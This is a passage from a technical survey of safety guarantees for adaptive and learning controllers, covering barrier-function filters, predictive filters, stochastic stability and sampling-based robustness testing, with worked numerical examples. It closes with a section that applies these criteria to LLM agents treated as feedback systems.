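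This is safe for every plant in the set but restrictive for most of them. If a is 1 and the disturbance is zero, x can approach 1.5/(1 + A) but not pass it. With A = 5, this limit is 0.25, so x cannot enter the upper three quarters of the range between 0 and 1.

Learning can win some of it back. A measurement at x = 0.25 gives a to within ±2, which lowers A from 5 to 3. The filter then lets x go further, where the next measurement is more precise:

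| Largest a still possible | Furthest x permitted | Precision of a measured there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | ±2.0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | ±1.3 |
| 2.3 | 0.45 | ±1.1 |
| 2.1 | 0.48 | ±1.0 |

The process converges to x = 0.5 and A = 2. If a were known exactly, x could reach 0.75, but the controller can't use part of the safe set because it can't go where it would collect the necessary data. A varying disturbance would help, since each measurement would then rule out different values of a.

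Set-membership identification discards the parameter values that contradict the data. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) combine it with barrier functions in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*. The set of possible values can only shrink, and they prove that the system remains safe as the permitted region grows.

An adaptive barrier function instead puts an estimate â into the filter and adjusts it with an adaptive law. For the same plant without a disturbance, let

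dâ/dt = γx and H = h − (a − â)²/(2γ).

Then dH/dt = −âx − u. The unknown a has cancelled, so the filter can control H without knowing it. And if H stays positive, so does h. In the original version by Taylor and Ames, the barrier function may never decrease, so the plant can never move closer to the boundary. Lopez and colleagues relax this to

−âx − u ≥ −α(h − E²/(2γ)),

where E is the largest possible error in â. The plant may now approach the boundary, but the filter reserves a margin of E²/(2γ) for what it does not know.

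With E = 4 and γ = 10, the margin is 0.8, and x has to start below 0.2. Raising γ to 80 reduces the margin to 0.1. Learning enough to reduce E to 1, with γ still at 10, reduces the margin to 0.05. Lopez and colleagues prefer better data to faster adaptation because a high adaptation rate has known side effects, such as the loss of delay margin in NASA's simulations.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) links the safety margin directly to the accuracy of the parameter estimate. Its proof of invariance does not require persistent excitation, and its filter permits every input that the corresponding robust filter would, and sometimes more. The evidence for improved performance comes from simulations, including one of a drone flying through a narrow gate.

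### Predictive safety filters

It is often hard to find a barrier function for a plant whose actuators have limits. A car one metre from a wall satisfies a rule about distance, but at high speed no amount of braking will keep it from hitting the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the search by calculating a backup plan at every time step. Given a requested input u_L, their filter chooses a sequence of N inputs that minimises

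|u_L − u₀|

subject to three conditions: the states follow the model, every state and input stays within its limits, and the last state lies in a terminal set where a known controller is safe indefinitely. The filter then works as follows:

1. If such a plan exists, apply its first input, which equals u_L whenever the request is safe.
2. If no new plan exists, follow the rest of the previous plan, recalculated over the steps that remain.
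3. If the previous plan has run out, the system is in the terminal set, so use the known controller there.

Because the model is imperfect, the plan has to keep further from the limits the further ahead it looks. The filter tightens each limit at step i by the fraction

ε(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where ε allows for model error and ρ describes how slowly feedback corrects a deviation. In their example, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the tightening grows from 2 per cent at the first step to 38 per cent at the twentieth. The task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees, starting with data only from near the bottom. The learning program succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the program broke the limits.

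*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, finds that they share a weakness, which is that they usually judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible, not by whether the original controller would have stayed safe on its own. A filter with a poor backup may therefore overrule a safe controller. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the backup itself adaptive. It predicts the manoeuvre from the current parameter estimates and tightens the safety conditions along it by proven bounds on the errors in those estimates. The test case is a simulated quadrotor with six unknown parameters.

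An adaptive system can also use backup plans to decide when to probe. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) pair each candidate probing manoeuvre with a plan for continuing the mission afterwards. Their program discards every pair that it can't verify as safe, then every pair that would exceed an exploration budget. It selects the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most. If no pair remains, the vehicle continues with its last verified plan. Many earlier versions of dual control added a weighted reward for information to the control objective, which could keep a vehicle exploring after the information had stopped being useful. The researchers applied their method to a quadrotor with unknown drag and a racing car with unknown tyre friction. For the car, the program checks safety on random samples of the unknowns,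 so the safety guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Switching to a trusted controller in flight

An aircraft can carry two controllers, an advanced one that adapts and a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to the simple controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Engineers must also verify the monitor and the switch, but they do not have to verify everything the adaptive controller might learn.

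The National Research Council described a similar division for geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a fixed volume of airspace. It expected that a geofencing system would probably need certification even if the aircraft's other systems had none. It also noted that autopilots already switch when something fails, but they do so by disengaging, which leaves the pilot with a sudden and sometimes unreasonable workload.

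The monitor has to act early. Suppose that a is 5 and the actuators limit u to between −10 and 10. The simple controller can bring x back from any value below 2, where the strongest input just balances the plant's growth. If switching takes 0.1 seconds, and the faulty controller pushes x outwards at full strength during that time, the monitor has to act before x exceeds 0.43. It should also wait before it hands control back, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make the system unstable.

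On the X-15, Adams did not disengage the adaptive controller. An automatic monitor might have done so and prevented the limit cycle, provided that it used a signal that saturation could not mask.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the closest recent flight test, of a barrier-function filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The test is strong evidence that such filters can work on a fast jet, but weaker evidence about adaptation, because the filter was restraining a human pilot.

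### Tests on robots in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed figures come from Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They put a barrier-function filter between a learned walking program and the motors of a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot. The filter enforces limits on joint position, speed and torque and prevents the robot from hitting itself. It had to work with an inaccurate model, since the manufacturer's figure for the robot's mass was wrong by more than 8 kilograms.

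| Violations per second on the real robot | No filter | Filter that stays close to the requested torques | Filter that stays close to the requested accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque limits | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed limits | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| All limits | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by up to 92 per cent, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which simple clipping would also have prevented. Speed violations fell by only a quarter with one version of the filter and rose with the other. The version that tracks torque also changed the requested torques less, by 2.6 newton metres on average, compared with 12.4 for the other.

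The filter barely reduced performance. When a robot arm was not near any limit, the filter changed its motion by less than half a millimetre. In simulated fast walking, the better version of the filter raised the median time before a run ended from 2.6 to 3.1 seconds. Most unfiltered runs ended when a joint passed its limit, whereas every filtered run ended in a fall. Muraccioli and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of stability.

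Other tests measured collisions or completed runs. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a ground robot with a learned filter completed all ten obstacle courses, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The mobile robot in *VertexCBF* (2026) avoided every collision in ten trials in which pedestrians deliberately walked into its path. Ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a true failure rate of about one in four. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) builds the safety limit into the planner of a robot arm carrying 6.8 kilograms. The arm stayed safe in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 30 and 40 per cent for two alternative methods.

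In most of these tests, the controller and the filter had stopped learning beforehand. The evidence on filters that adapt during operation comes from small quadrotors. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, used a neural network to update the filter's model during flight, and a 38-gram quadrotor kept a safe distance from an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares 250,000 possible combinations of sideways force with the last three measurements and uses the best match. This worked even with a swinging payload, whose force keeps changing. A filter without adaptation could not be given the same test because it had already broken the safety limit with the payload attached.

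The aircraft has to be safe from the start, but learning takes time. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), the main network starts training only after at least 500 samples, about 4 seconds of flight. Meanwhile, a second mechanism updates the filter ten times a second, using only the last second of data.

### Regret as a rival criterion

Much of the theory of learning controllers uses a different criterion, regret, which measures how much worse a controller did than one that knew the plant from the beginning. Consider a plant that evolves in steps, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, where A and B are unknown and w is noise. Each step has a cost c that is quadratic in the state and the input, as in the LQR. After T steps,

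regret = Σ c(x_t, u_t) − T J*,

where J* is the average cost per step of the best linear controller for the true A and B. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the best possible.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the lowest regret any method can guarantee for every plant grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves this rate by treating the current estimates of A and B as correct and adding a little random noise to the input.

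The square root comes from the conflict between control and learning. Without added noise, a settled controller makes the input a fixed multiple of the state, and the effects of A and B can no longer be separated using the data. Noise with variance s allows them to be separated, but adds about sT to the total loss over T steps. The squared error of the estimates is then about 1/(sT), and each step adds a loss proportional to it, for a total of about 1/s. The sum sT + 1/s is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

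Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, show that adding up the decrease of a Lyapunov function over time gives a bound on the accumulated squared error that closely resembles a bound on regret. In the three-equation example, the accumulated x² stays bounded for all time.

Low regret can imply stability. In *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) prove that a loop with a linear feedback controller is asymptotically stable if its regret grows no faster than T. Roughly, an unstable loop would accumulate cost faster than that. But their theorem excludes adaptive controllers, whose gains depend on past measurements. This matters because an adaptive loop can have an unstable equilibrium and still have a low cost. In the three-equation example with a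 and γ both 1, a tiny push from the unstable equilibrium at k = 0 leads to a total cost of only 2.

The cost must also reflect every state at every time. Karapetyan and colleagues give a counterexample in which later costs count for less. If the cost at each step is x² and x grows by 5 per cent a step, the cost grows by about 10 per cent a step. If each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before, the total cost stays below 130 times the first step's cost, even though x grows without limit.

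Even when regret does imply stability, it does not limit the worst excursion. If the cost is x² and regret may reach √T, the regret bound over 10,000 steps is 100, which one excursion to x = 10 would use up. Over 100 million steps, the bound would cover an excursion to x = 100. As the number of steps increases, the permitted excursion keeps growing while the average excess cost falls towards zero, so a crash that lasts one step hardly affects the average.

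Researchers have therefore added limits that apply at every step. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, require each limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Their algorithm finds the controller that would be best if the uncertain parameters were favourable, then scales it back towards a known safe controller until it meets the limits under unfavourable assumptions. Its regret still grows like √T, whereas the regret of earlier methods for plants with several states grew like T^(2/3). After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

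The guarantee is weaker than forward invariance. If δ is 1 per cent, a controller may break a limit an average of 100 times in 10,000 steps, and because the noise is unbounded, a violation can be any size. The benchmark controller has to obey the same limits, so the regret does not include the performance lost by obeying them.

### Wrong models, missing actions and fixed limits

Every guarantee for a safety filter depends on a model and a bound on its error. In the example with A = 5, the filter keeps x below 1 for every a from 1 to 5, but if a is 6, x drifts towards 1.5. For smaller errors, Muraccioli and colleagues prove that a joint's speed can exceed its limit by at most the error in the predicted acceleration divided by the barrier constant α. A designer who knows that error can tighten the limit to compensate. *VertexCBF* attributes its small violations to tyre slip, actuator behaviour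 and delayed perception, none of which the training model included.

Sometimes no safe action exists. If a is 5 and the actuators limit u to between −4 and 4, no input can hold x at 1, and the largest invariant set ends at 0.8. Model errors can push a system into such a state even if the filter was designed to avoid it. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to where safe plans exist. In the simulations of the H1 on uneven ground, the limits conflicted in about 5 per cent of cases for one version of the filter and 11 per cent for the other. The robot then fell back on damping its joints or on the unfiltered commands with clipped torque, neither of which guarantees safety. *FAITH* (2026) has the robot choose the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In a demonstration,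 a humanoid recovers from a light push and, when it cannot recover, falls away from the objects it has to protect.

A fixed safe set can also rule out an adaptation the system needs. A limit of 12 on the gain k is sensible when a is at most 5, but if damage raises a to 12, the limit prevents recovery. Holling's grasslands lost their resistance to drought when ranchers kept grazing within narrow bounds. For an aircraft with a damaged wing, the attitudes that keep it flying may lie outside the limits set for an intact one. Set-membership learning does not solve this, because it enlarges the permitted region only within the safe set the designer chose. Someone has to be able to change that set during operation, but if the adaptive controller can change it, the set no longer limits the controller.

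## Random and nondeterministic behaviour

If noise can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee that a plant will stay within its limits. The best available guarantee is a probability of staying within them, which requires that the underlying probabilities exist and are known. Tests that look identical can also give different results for reasons other than chance, and analysing these cases requires different mathematics.

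### Three sources of unrepeatable results

Suppose a tester records a state x at regular steps. Each step multiplies x by either 2 or 1/4, and each multiplier appears about half the time. Quite different systems could produce these counts.

| What picks the multiplier | Suitable mathematics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, like the toss of a fair coin | Probability theory and stochastic stability | Almost every run shrinks to zero |
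| An attacker, or anything else without known probabilities | Reachable sets, games, worst-case robustness | x may double at every step from now on |
| A hidden switch that alternates between the two | State estimation, or a model with a larger state | x halves every two steps |

A tester could tell the switch from the coin by the order of the multipliers, because with the switch a doubling always follows a quartering. No finite record can rule out the attacker, because the attacker may have behaved like a coin so far. The three-equation example resembles the switch if the tester does not record the gain k.

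The National Research Council's definition of nondeterminism refers to random influences, but computer scientists often use the word for choices without probabilities. *Proving time bounds for randomized distributed algorithms* uses a model in which some steps are random and others are free choices, such as which of several programs runs next. An imaginary adversary makes the free choices according to a rule. *Ioco Theory for Probabilistic Automata* (2015) lets this rule depend on the whole history of the run. Once the rule is fixed, every finite path has a probability, and the analyst can look for the rule that makes failure most likely.

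Suppose a computer runs two tasks in an unspecified order, and fails with probability 0.1 per cent in one order and 10 per cent in the other. A tester who picks the order by tossing a coin will measure a failure rate of about 5 per cent. But the real scheduler may always pick the worse order, so the tester can guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 10 per cent.

Designers often know that a process is random without knowing its probabilities. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that Bellman and Kalaba divided control processes into deterministic, stochastic and adaptive ones. In an adaptive process, the designer knows very little about the dynamics and may not even know the statistics of the random inputs. Badings (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, similarly separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of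 knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

### Stability of a random system

Suppose that zero is an equilibrium, so the noise has no effect there, and let x_t be the state at step t. The main definitions differ in what has to become small:

- Stability in probability: for every ε > 0, the probability that |x_t| ever exceeds ε tends to zero as the start x₀ approaches zero.
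- Almost-sure asymptotic stability: with probability 1, the path converges to zero, and its largest departure shrinks to zero as x₀ does.
- Mean-square stability: the average of |x_t|² over all possible runs stays below any chosen limit at every step if x₀ is close enough to zero. In the asymptotic version, this average also tends to zero.

Lyapunov's method needs one change. The function V no longer has to fall along every path, only on average:

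E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ (1 − α)V(x_t), with 0 < α < 1.

The left side is the expected value of V at the next step, given the present state. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (Qin, Cao and Anderson, 2019) gives the standard results, due to Kushner. If V lies between two positive multiples of |x|^a for some a > 0, this drift condition implies that almost every path converges to zero exponentially fast. The expected value of V after t steps is at most (1 − α)^t V(x₀). These expected values have a finite sum, so on almost every path V reaches each positive level only finitely many times. If a = 2, the condition also implies mean-square stability. The probability that V ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x₀)/λ.

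The theorem requires x_t to contain everything that affects the probabilities for the next step, so in an adaptive system x_t must include the controller's parameters. Qin and colleagues relax the condition that V decrease at every step, letting it decrease over several steps instead. In their example, one step cuts the first of two state variables to a fifth of its value, and the next cuts the other to 0.6 or 0.8 of its value. The larger of the two variables may stay the same for one step, but it falls by at least 20 per cent over any two steps.

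The expectation is often hard to calculate. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, avoid this calculation when they train neural networks to model noisy systems. They force the predicted mean to approach zero and the predicted variance to vanish with it. Together, these conditions ensure mean-square stability, which a shrinking mean alone would not.

Many real disturbances, such as gusts, do not vanish at the equilibrium. If x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + w_t, where w_t is normally distributed noise with variance 1, x settles into random motion with a standard deviation of 1.15. Its absolute value exceeds 5 about once in 67,000 steps, so it is certain to exceed 5 at some point in a long enough run. Practical resilience, which sets a time horizon, fits this case better than any of the three definitions.

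### Shrinking in almost every run, growing on average

The coin-tossing system at the start of this section is stable by one definition and unstable by another. Each step multiplies the average of x by (2 + 1/4)/2 = 1.125, so the average grows by 12.5 per cent a step. But one doubling and one quartering together halve x, and over a long run they occur about equally often. Starting from x = 1:

| Steps | Median of x | Average of x | Runs above their starting value |
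|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 10.5 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 130,000 | 0.04% |

After 100 steps, over 99 per cent of the average comes from runs with at least 80 doublings, which occur about once in 1.8 billion runs. A simulation of a million runs would almost certainly include none of them and give a much lower average. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) proves that, for a similar process in continuous time, the average over any finite number of runs eventually decays too.

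The drift condition holds for V = √|x|, because each step multiplies the expected value of V by (√2 + 1/2)/2 = 0.957. The system is therefore almost surely stable. For V = x² the factor is 2.03, so the system is not mean-square stable. *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) finds that, in a class of continuous-time equations, exponential decay of the moments implies that almost every path decays. As in this example, the reverse does not hold, because rare large fluctuations can keep the moments from decaying.

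A safety engineer should not rely on either result alone, because almost-sure convergence allows a destructive excursion on the way, and the growing average describes values of x at which a real plant would already have broken. The more useful number is the probability that x ever reaches a harmful level. Let q be the probability that x ever reaches twice its present value. Either the next step doubles it, or x falls to a quarter and must then double three times, so

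q = 1/2 + q³/2.

The relevant solution is q = 0.618. If the plant breaks when its state reaches eight times the starting value, the probability of failure is 0.618³, or 24 per cent, even though almost every path in the mathematical model converges to zero. In a fleet of 10,000 such systems, about 81 would at some point exceed 1,000 times their starting value. Without the exact solution, the drift condition with V = √|x| still gives an upper bound of 35 per cent on the probability of failure.

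Mean-square stability is the better requirement when harm grows with the size of an excursion, as heat in a motor grows with the square of the current. It is also stricter. With a biased coin, almost every run shrinks if the probability of doubling is below 0.67, but the mean square shrinks only if that probability is below 0.24.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue that the expected reward is a poor objective when the average over many runs differs from the average over one long run. In their example, a delivery robot can take a direct route, which earns about 89 points a trip on average but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone destroys the robot, or a safe route that always earns 80. The direct route is better for a single trip, but a robot that keeps using it will almost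 surely be destroyed.

The robot example is weaker evidence against expected values than it appears. The expected total over a working life of 23 or more trips already favours the safe route, so the mistake is to compare single trips. The argument against expected values is stronger when gains multiply. In a coin game that Baumann and colleagues describe, a player wins 50 per cent of the stake or loses 40 per cent. Players who stake everything each round gain 5 per cent a round on average, but the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. A standard learning algorithm trained on this game also ended with less than it started with. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes an objective that combines the expected reward with the growth rate along a single run, and lets the designer choose how to weight them.

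### Robustness by sampling

Probabilistic robustness requires that a requirement hold for most systems in a set, rather than all of them. The designer puts a probability distribution on the set and allows a failure rate of at most ε. In the three-equation example without delay, with k held at 4.992 and a between 1 and 5, the loop is not robust in the worst-case sense because it is unstable for a above 4.992. If a is uniformly distributed over this range, only 0.2 per cent of the plants are unstable, so the loop meets the probabilistic criterion with ε at 1 per cent.

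For most systems nobody can calculate the failure rate exactly, so engineers draw N plants at random and simulate each one. If the true failure rate is above ε, the probability that all N pass is less than (1 − ε)^N. To keep this below δ, they need

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the required number of samples N is 688. After 688 passes and no failures, an engineer can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. Here, confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than once in 1,000 attempts. Tempo and Dabbene (1997) noted in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* that these explicit bounds require far fewer samples than classical results. The required sample size does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, whereas the time needed to compute μ exactly can grow exponentially with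 that number.

A test that allows no failures rejects many acceptable systems. The loop with k at 4.992 would pass 688 samples only about a quarter of the time, even though its failure rate is a fifth of the limit. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give sample sizes that allow m failures:

N ≥ (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ))) / ε.

With ten failures allowed, N rises to 2,867 for the same confidence, and the loop passes 97 per cent of the time.

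### When the sampling bound misleads

The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, which makes it impractical to test directly for very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing one failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

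Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood also concluded, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

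Simulation can estimate the probabilities of rarer events if the model is known. In the coin example, x reaches 2⁴⁰ times its starting value with probability 0.618⁴⁰, about four in a billion. An engineer can simulate a biased coin that doubles x 81 per cent of the time, so that every run reaches that level, and then correct for the bias. With this bias the correction is the same for every run, so even one run gives the exact probability. But the method estimates the probability in the model, so it cannot reveal a programming error or a physical effect that the model leaves out.

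The result also depends on the distribution from which the test conditions are drawn. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu use two worst-case criteria to defend the uniform distribution when the true one is unknown. No default choice protects against a poor match with actual use. If the plants in service all have values of a between 4.9 and 5, the loop with k at 4.992 fails for 8 per cent of them instead of 0.2 per cent. If no condition is more than c times as common in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most c times the rate in the test. Here c is 40, and the failure rate rises by that full factor.

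Adaptation causes a different error, because the samples no longer come from one system. In the three-equation example with a and γ both 1, k starting at 3 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, each test consists of pushing x to 0.25 and checking that it returns to zero. Every push raises k slightly. In a calculation that includes the delay and treats k as constant within each test, k reaches its stability limit of 15.1 after about 760 pushes. The first 688 tests would all succeed, so the formula would put the failure rate at 1 per cent or less shortly before the loop becomes unstable.

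Resetting k before each test makes the tests independent, but the results then apply only to a controller that has just been switched on. Drawing k at random would cover later stages if the tester knows which values k will take in service. Those values depend on the disturbances the system will meet and how long it will run. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a system whose failure rate varies with time needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate the rate at each point in the mission.

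### Designing and checking with samples

Testing a controller on the same samples that guided its design makes it look better than it is. If an engineer tries 100 candidates on the same set and keeps one that passes, the required number of samples rises from 688 to 1,146, because any of the 100 might have passed by luck.

The scenario approach handles infinitely many candidates. The designer draws N plants at random and chooses the best controller that meets the requirement for all of them. Suppose the requirement is convex in the controller's parameters, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. Then the result depends on at most as many samples as there are parameters, and the rest act roughly like an independent test. With ε and δ as before, the bound in Alamo and colleagues gives about 700 samples for one parameter, 2,706 for ten and 14,289 for a hundred.

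Neural-network controllers rarely satisfy the convexity condition. Alamo and colleagues propose a loop that suits them better, in which a program generates a candidate controller, tests it on fresh samples, and generates another if that one fails. Keeping the overall confidence at 99.9 per cent requires increasing the test from 741 samples for the first candidate to 1,202 for the tenth. An adaptive controller in effect becomes a new candidate every time it changes its parameters. If it does so 100 times a second, there is no time to validate each one.

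Statistical model checking uses random simulations to estimate how often a system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time, such as the earlier one about a car returning to its lane. Estimating a probability takes many more runs than showing that it is small. A standard bound requires about 38,000 runs to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the model includes choices that have no assigned probabilities, the simulator also needs a rule for making them, and an arbitrary rule may hide the worst case, as in the example of the two tasks.

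Conformal prediction gives a guaranteed error bound for any predictor, however poor. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors in its predictions of where pedestrians will be. It sorts them by size and uses the 95th smallest as its safety distance. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling within the safety distance, whatever the distribution of the errors.

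The argument fails when conditions change, for example because pedestrians react to the robot's new behaviour. Adaptive conformal methods respond by adjusting the bound after each prediction. Let p be the intended miss rate, and let the bound at step t cover a fraction 1 − q_t of past errors. Set m_t to 1 if the actual error exceeds the bound and to 0 otherwise. Then

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(p − m_t).

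This is an adaptive law with adaptation rate γ. A miss lowers q and widens the bound, and a success narrows it slightly. If the bound becomes unlimited when q falls below 0 and empty when q exceeds 1, q cannot move far outside that range. Summing the equation over T steps then shows that the actual miss rate differs from p by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps, for any sequence of errors.

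This result requires no assumption about probability, so it also holds against an adversary. But it limits only the average rate of misses over time, so misses can still cluster just after a sudden change, when a robot most needs a reliable prediction. An unlimited bound also satisfies the formula but leaves the robot no safe direction to move.

### The choice between worst-case and probabilistic criteria

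Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a probabilistic guarantee can be safer than a worst-case one, because a worst-case design does not account for anything outside its uncertainty set. Many control engineers hold the opposite view, since a probabilistic guarantee accepts some failures. The paper compares two controllers for the plant dx/dt = px + qu, where p and q are uncertain. The most likely values are −10 for p and 20 for q, with standard deviations of 10 and 5.

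The worst-case controller stabilises every plant for which p and q are each within 17 of those values, whereas a plain gain of 2 fails for 0.02 per cent of this set. But the set contains only 91 per cent of the plants that may occur. The worst-case controller becomes unstable when p reaches 10, just beyond the edge of the set at 7, while the plain gain fails only when p is more than twice q. Over all plants, the worst-case controller fails 2.3 per cent of the time, 112 times as often as the plain gain. In a second example, it fails 22,000 times as often.

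The comparison shows that a guarantee can be worse than none if it covers too small a set. It is less convincing as an argument against worst-case design in general, because a designer who had widened the set to include p = 10 would have rejected the worst-case controller. The calculated risks also depend on normal distributions, whose tails engineers can check against data least often.

Worst-case criteria are better suited to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the 0.02 per cent of cases that fail. They also matter when failures recur. If 1 per cent of conditions cause a crash and each flight meets new conditions, one flight in a hundred crashes. If the uncertainty is instead about a fixed property of the design, such as an error in the aerodynamic model, there is a 1 per cent chance that every aircraft of that type is unsafe. Probabilistic criteria are better suited to frequent,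 well-measured variation, such as gusts or manufacturing tolerances, where designing for every combination would reduce performance too much.

A designer can combine randomness and nondeterminism by allowing a set of possible probabilities and designing for the worst of them. If an adversary can change the coin's probability of doubling at each step but never raise it above 0.6, almost every run still shrinks to zero. To keep the average from growing, the limit would have to be 0.43.

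## Applying the criteria to AI agents

Engineers can write equations for an aircraft or a pendulum, but no comparable equations describe how an AI agent will behave. The agents in this section combine a language model (a program that generates text) with tools such as a web browser or a database. Software called a harness runs them in a loop. It assembles the model's input, passes the model's output to the tools and puts the results into the next input. The loop looks like feedback control, but evaluators have to define a state, a distance between behaviours, a reference behaviour and a set of disturbances before they can judge its stability, robustness or resilience.

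### What has to be supplied

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines the state as the context window, which is all the text the model can read at one step, plus any memory that persists between steps. The model samples each action with probabilities that depend on what the harness shows it, so the harness acts as the controller. This definition of the state leaves out the environment, such as the files and websites the agent works on. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) includes the environment, along with the agent's adjustable parameters, active controller and current goal.

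Even a long list may be incomplete. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives the example of an agent that stores a date-formatting tool, set to its own preferred format, in a shared registry. A second agent later calls the tool by name, receives dates in an unexpected format and produces a wrong analysis, but standard logs show only a successful call.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the distance between an agent's behaviors. Some use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and others compare sequences of actions. Either measure can give a small distance between behaviors with very different consequences. For example, a command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the real one.

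The reference behaviour is unclear because most tasks have no equilibrium, and many have several acceptable answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that even failure is ambiguous, since an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way. It also notes that agents may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A tester can still specify a set of disturbances, as for any robustness claim, but has little reason to expect them to resemble those in actual use.

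### Agents as feedback systems

Eslami and Yu study agents that supervise a controlled plant. They distinguish five levels of authority, from running a fixed controller to changing the agent's own goals. Their main result is a "stability budget":

r > b₁ρ + b₂η + b₃τ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

Here r is the rate at which a Lyapunov function V decays if the agent changes nothing. The agent adapts its parameters at a speed of at most ρ and revises its goals at a speed of at most η, and τ is the total delay. The average time between controller switches is T₁, and V may grow by a factor of ν₁ at each switch. The average time between workflow changes is T₂, and V may grow by a factor of ν₂ at each change. The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ depend on the system. Suppose r is 1 per second, adaptation reduces this rate by 0.3 and delay reduces it by 0.2, and the goals and workflow stay fixed. If V can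 double at each controller switch, the average time between switches must be more than 1.4 seconds.

The budget extends the earlier example in which switching between two stable systems made the state grow. In a simulation with two state variables and no adaptation or delay, the theory required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable when switches were less than about 1.2 seconds apart. These figures match well, but the simulation contained no language model, and Eslami and Yu set the ambiguity of language to zero. They also concede that the constants may be hard to verify for language models.

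A more basic problem is that the theorem behind the full budget places two conditions on V that conflict when the parameters or goals are frozen at a nonzero value. The first requires V to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and goals, which keeps V above a positive number. The second requires V to decay exponentially toward zero while the parameters and goals are frozen. The narrower theorem, for adaptation and switching alone, avoids this conflict because it bounds V by the plant's state only.

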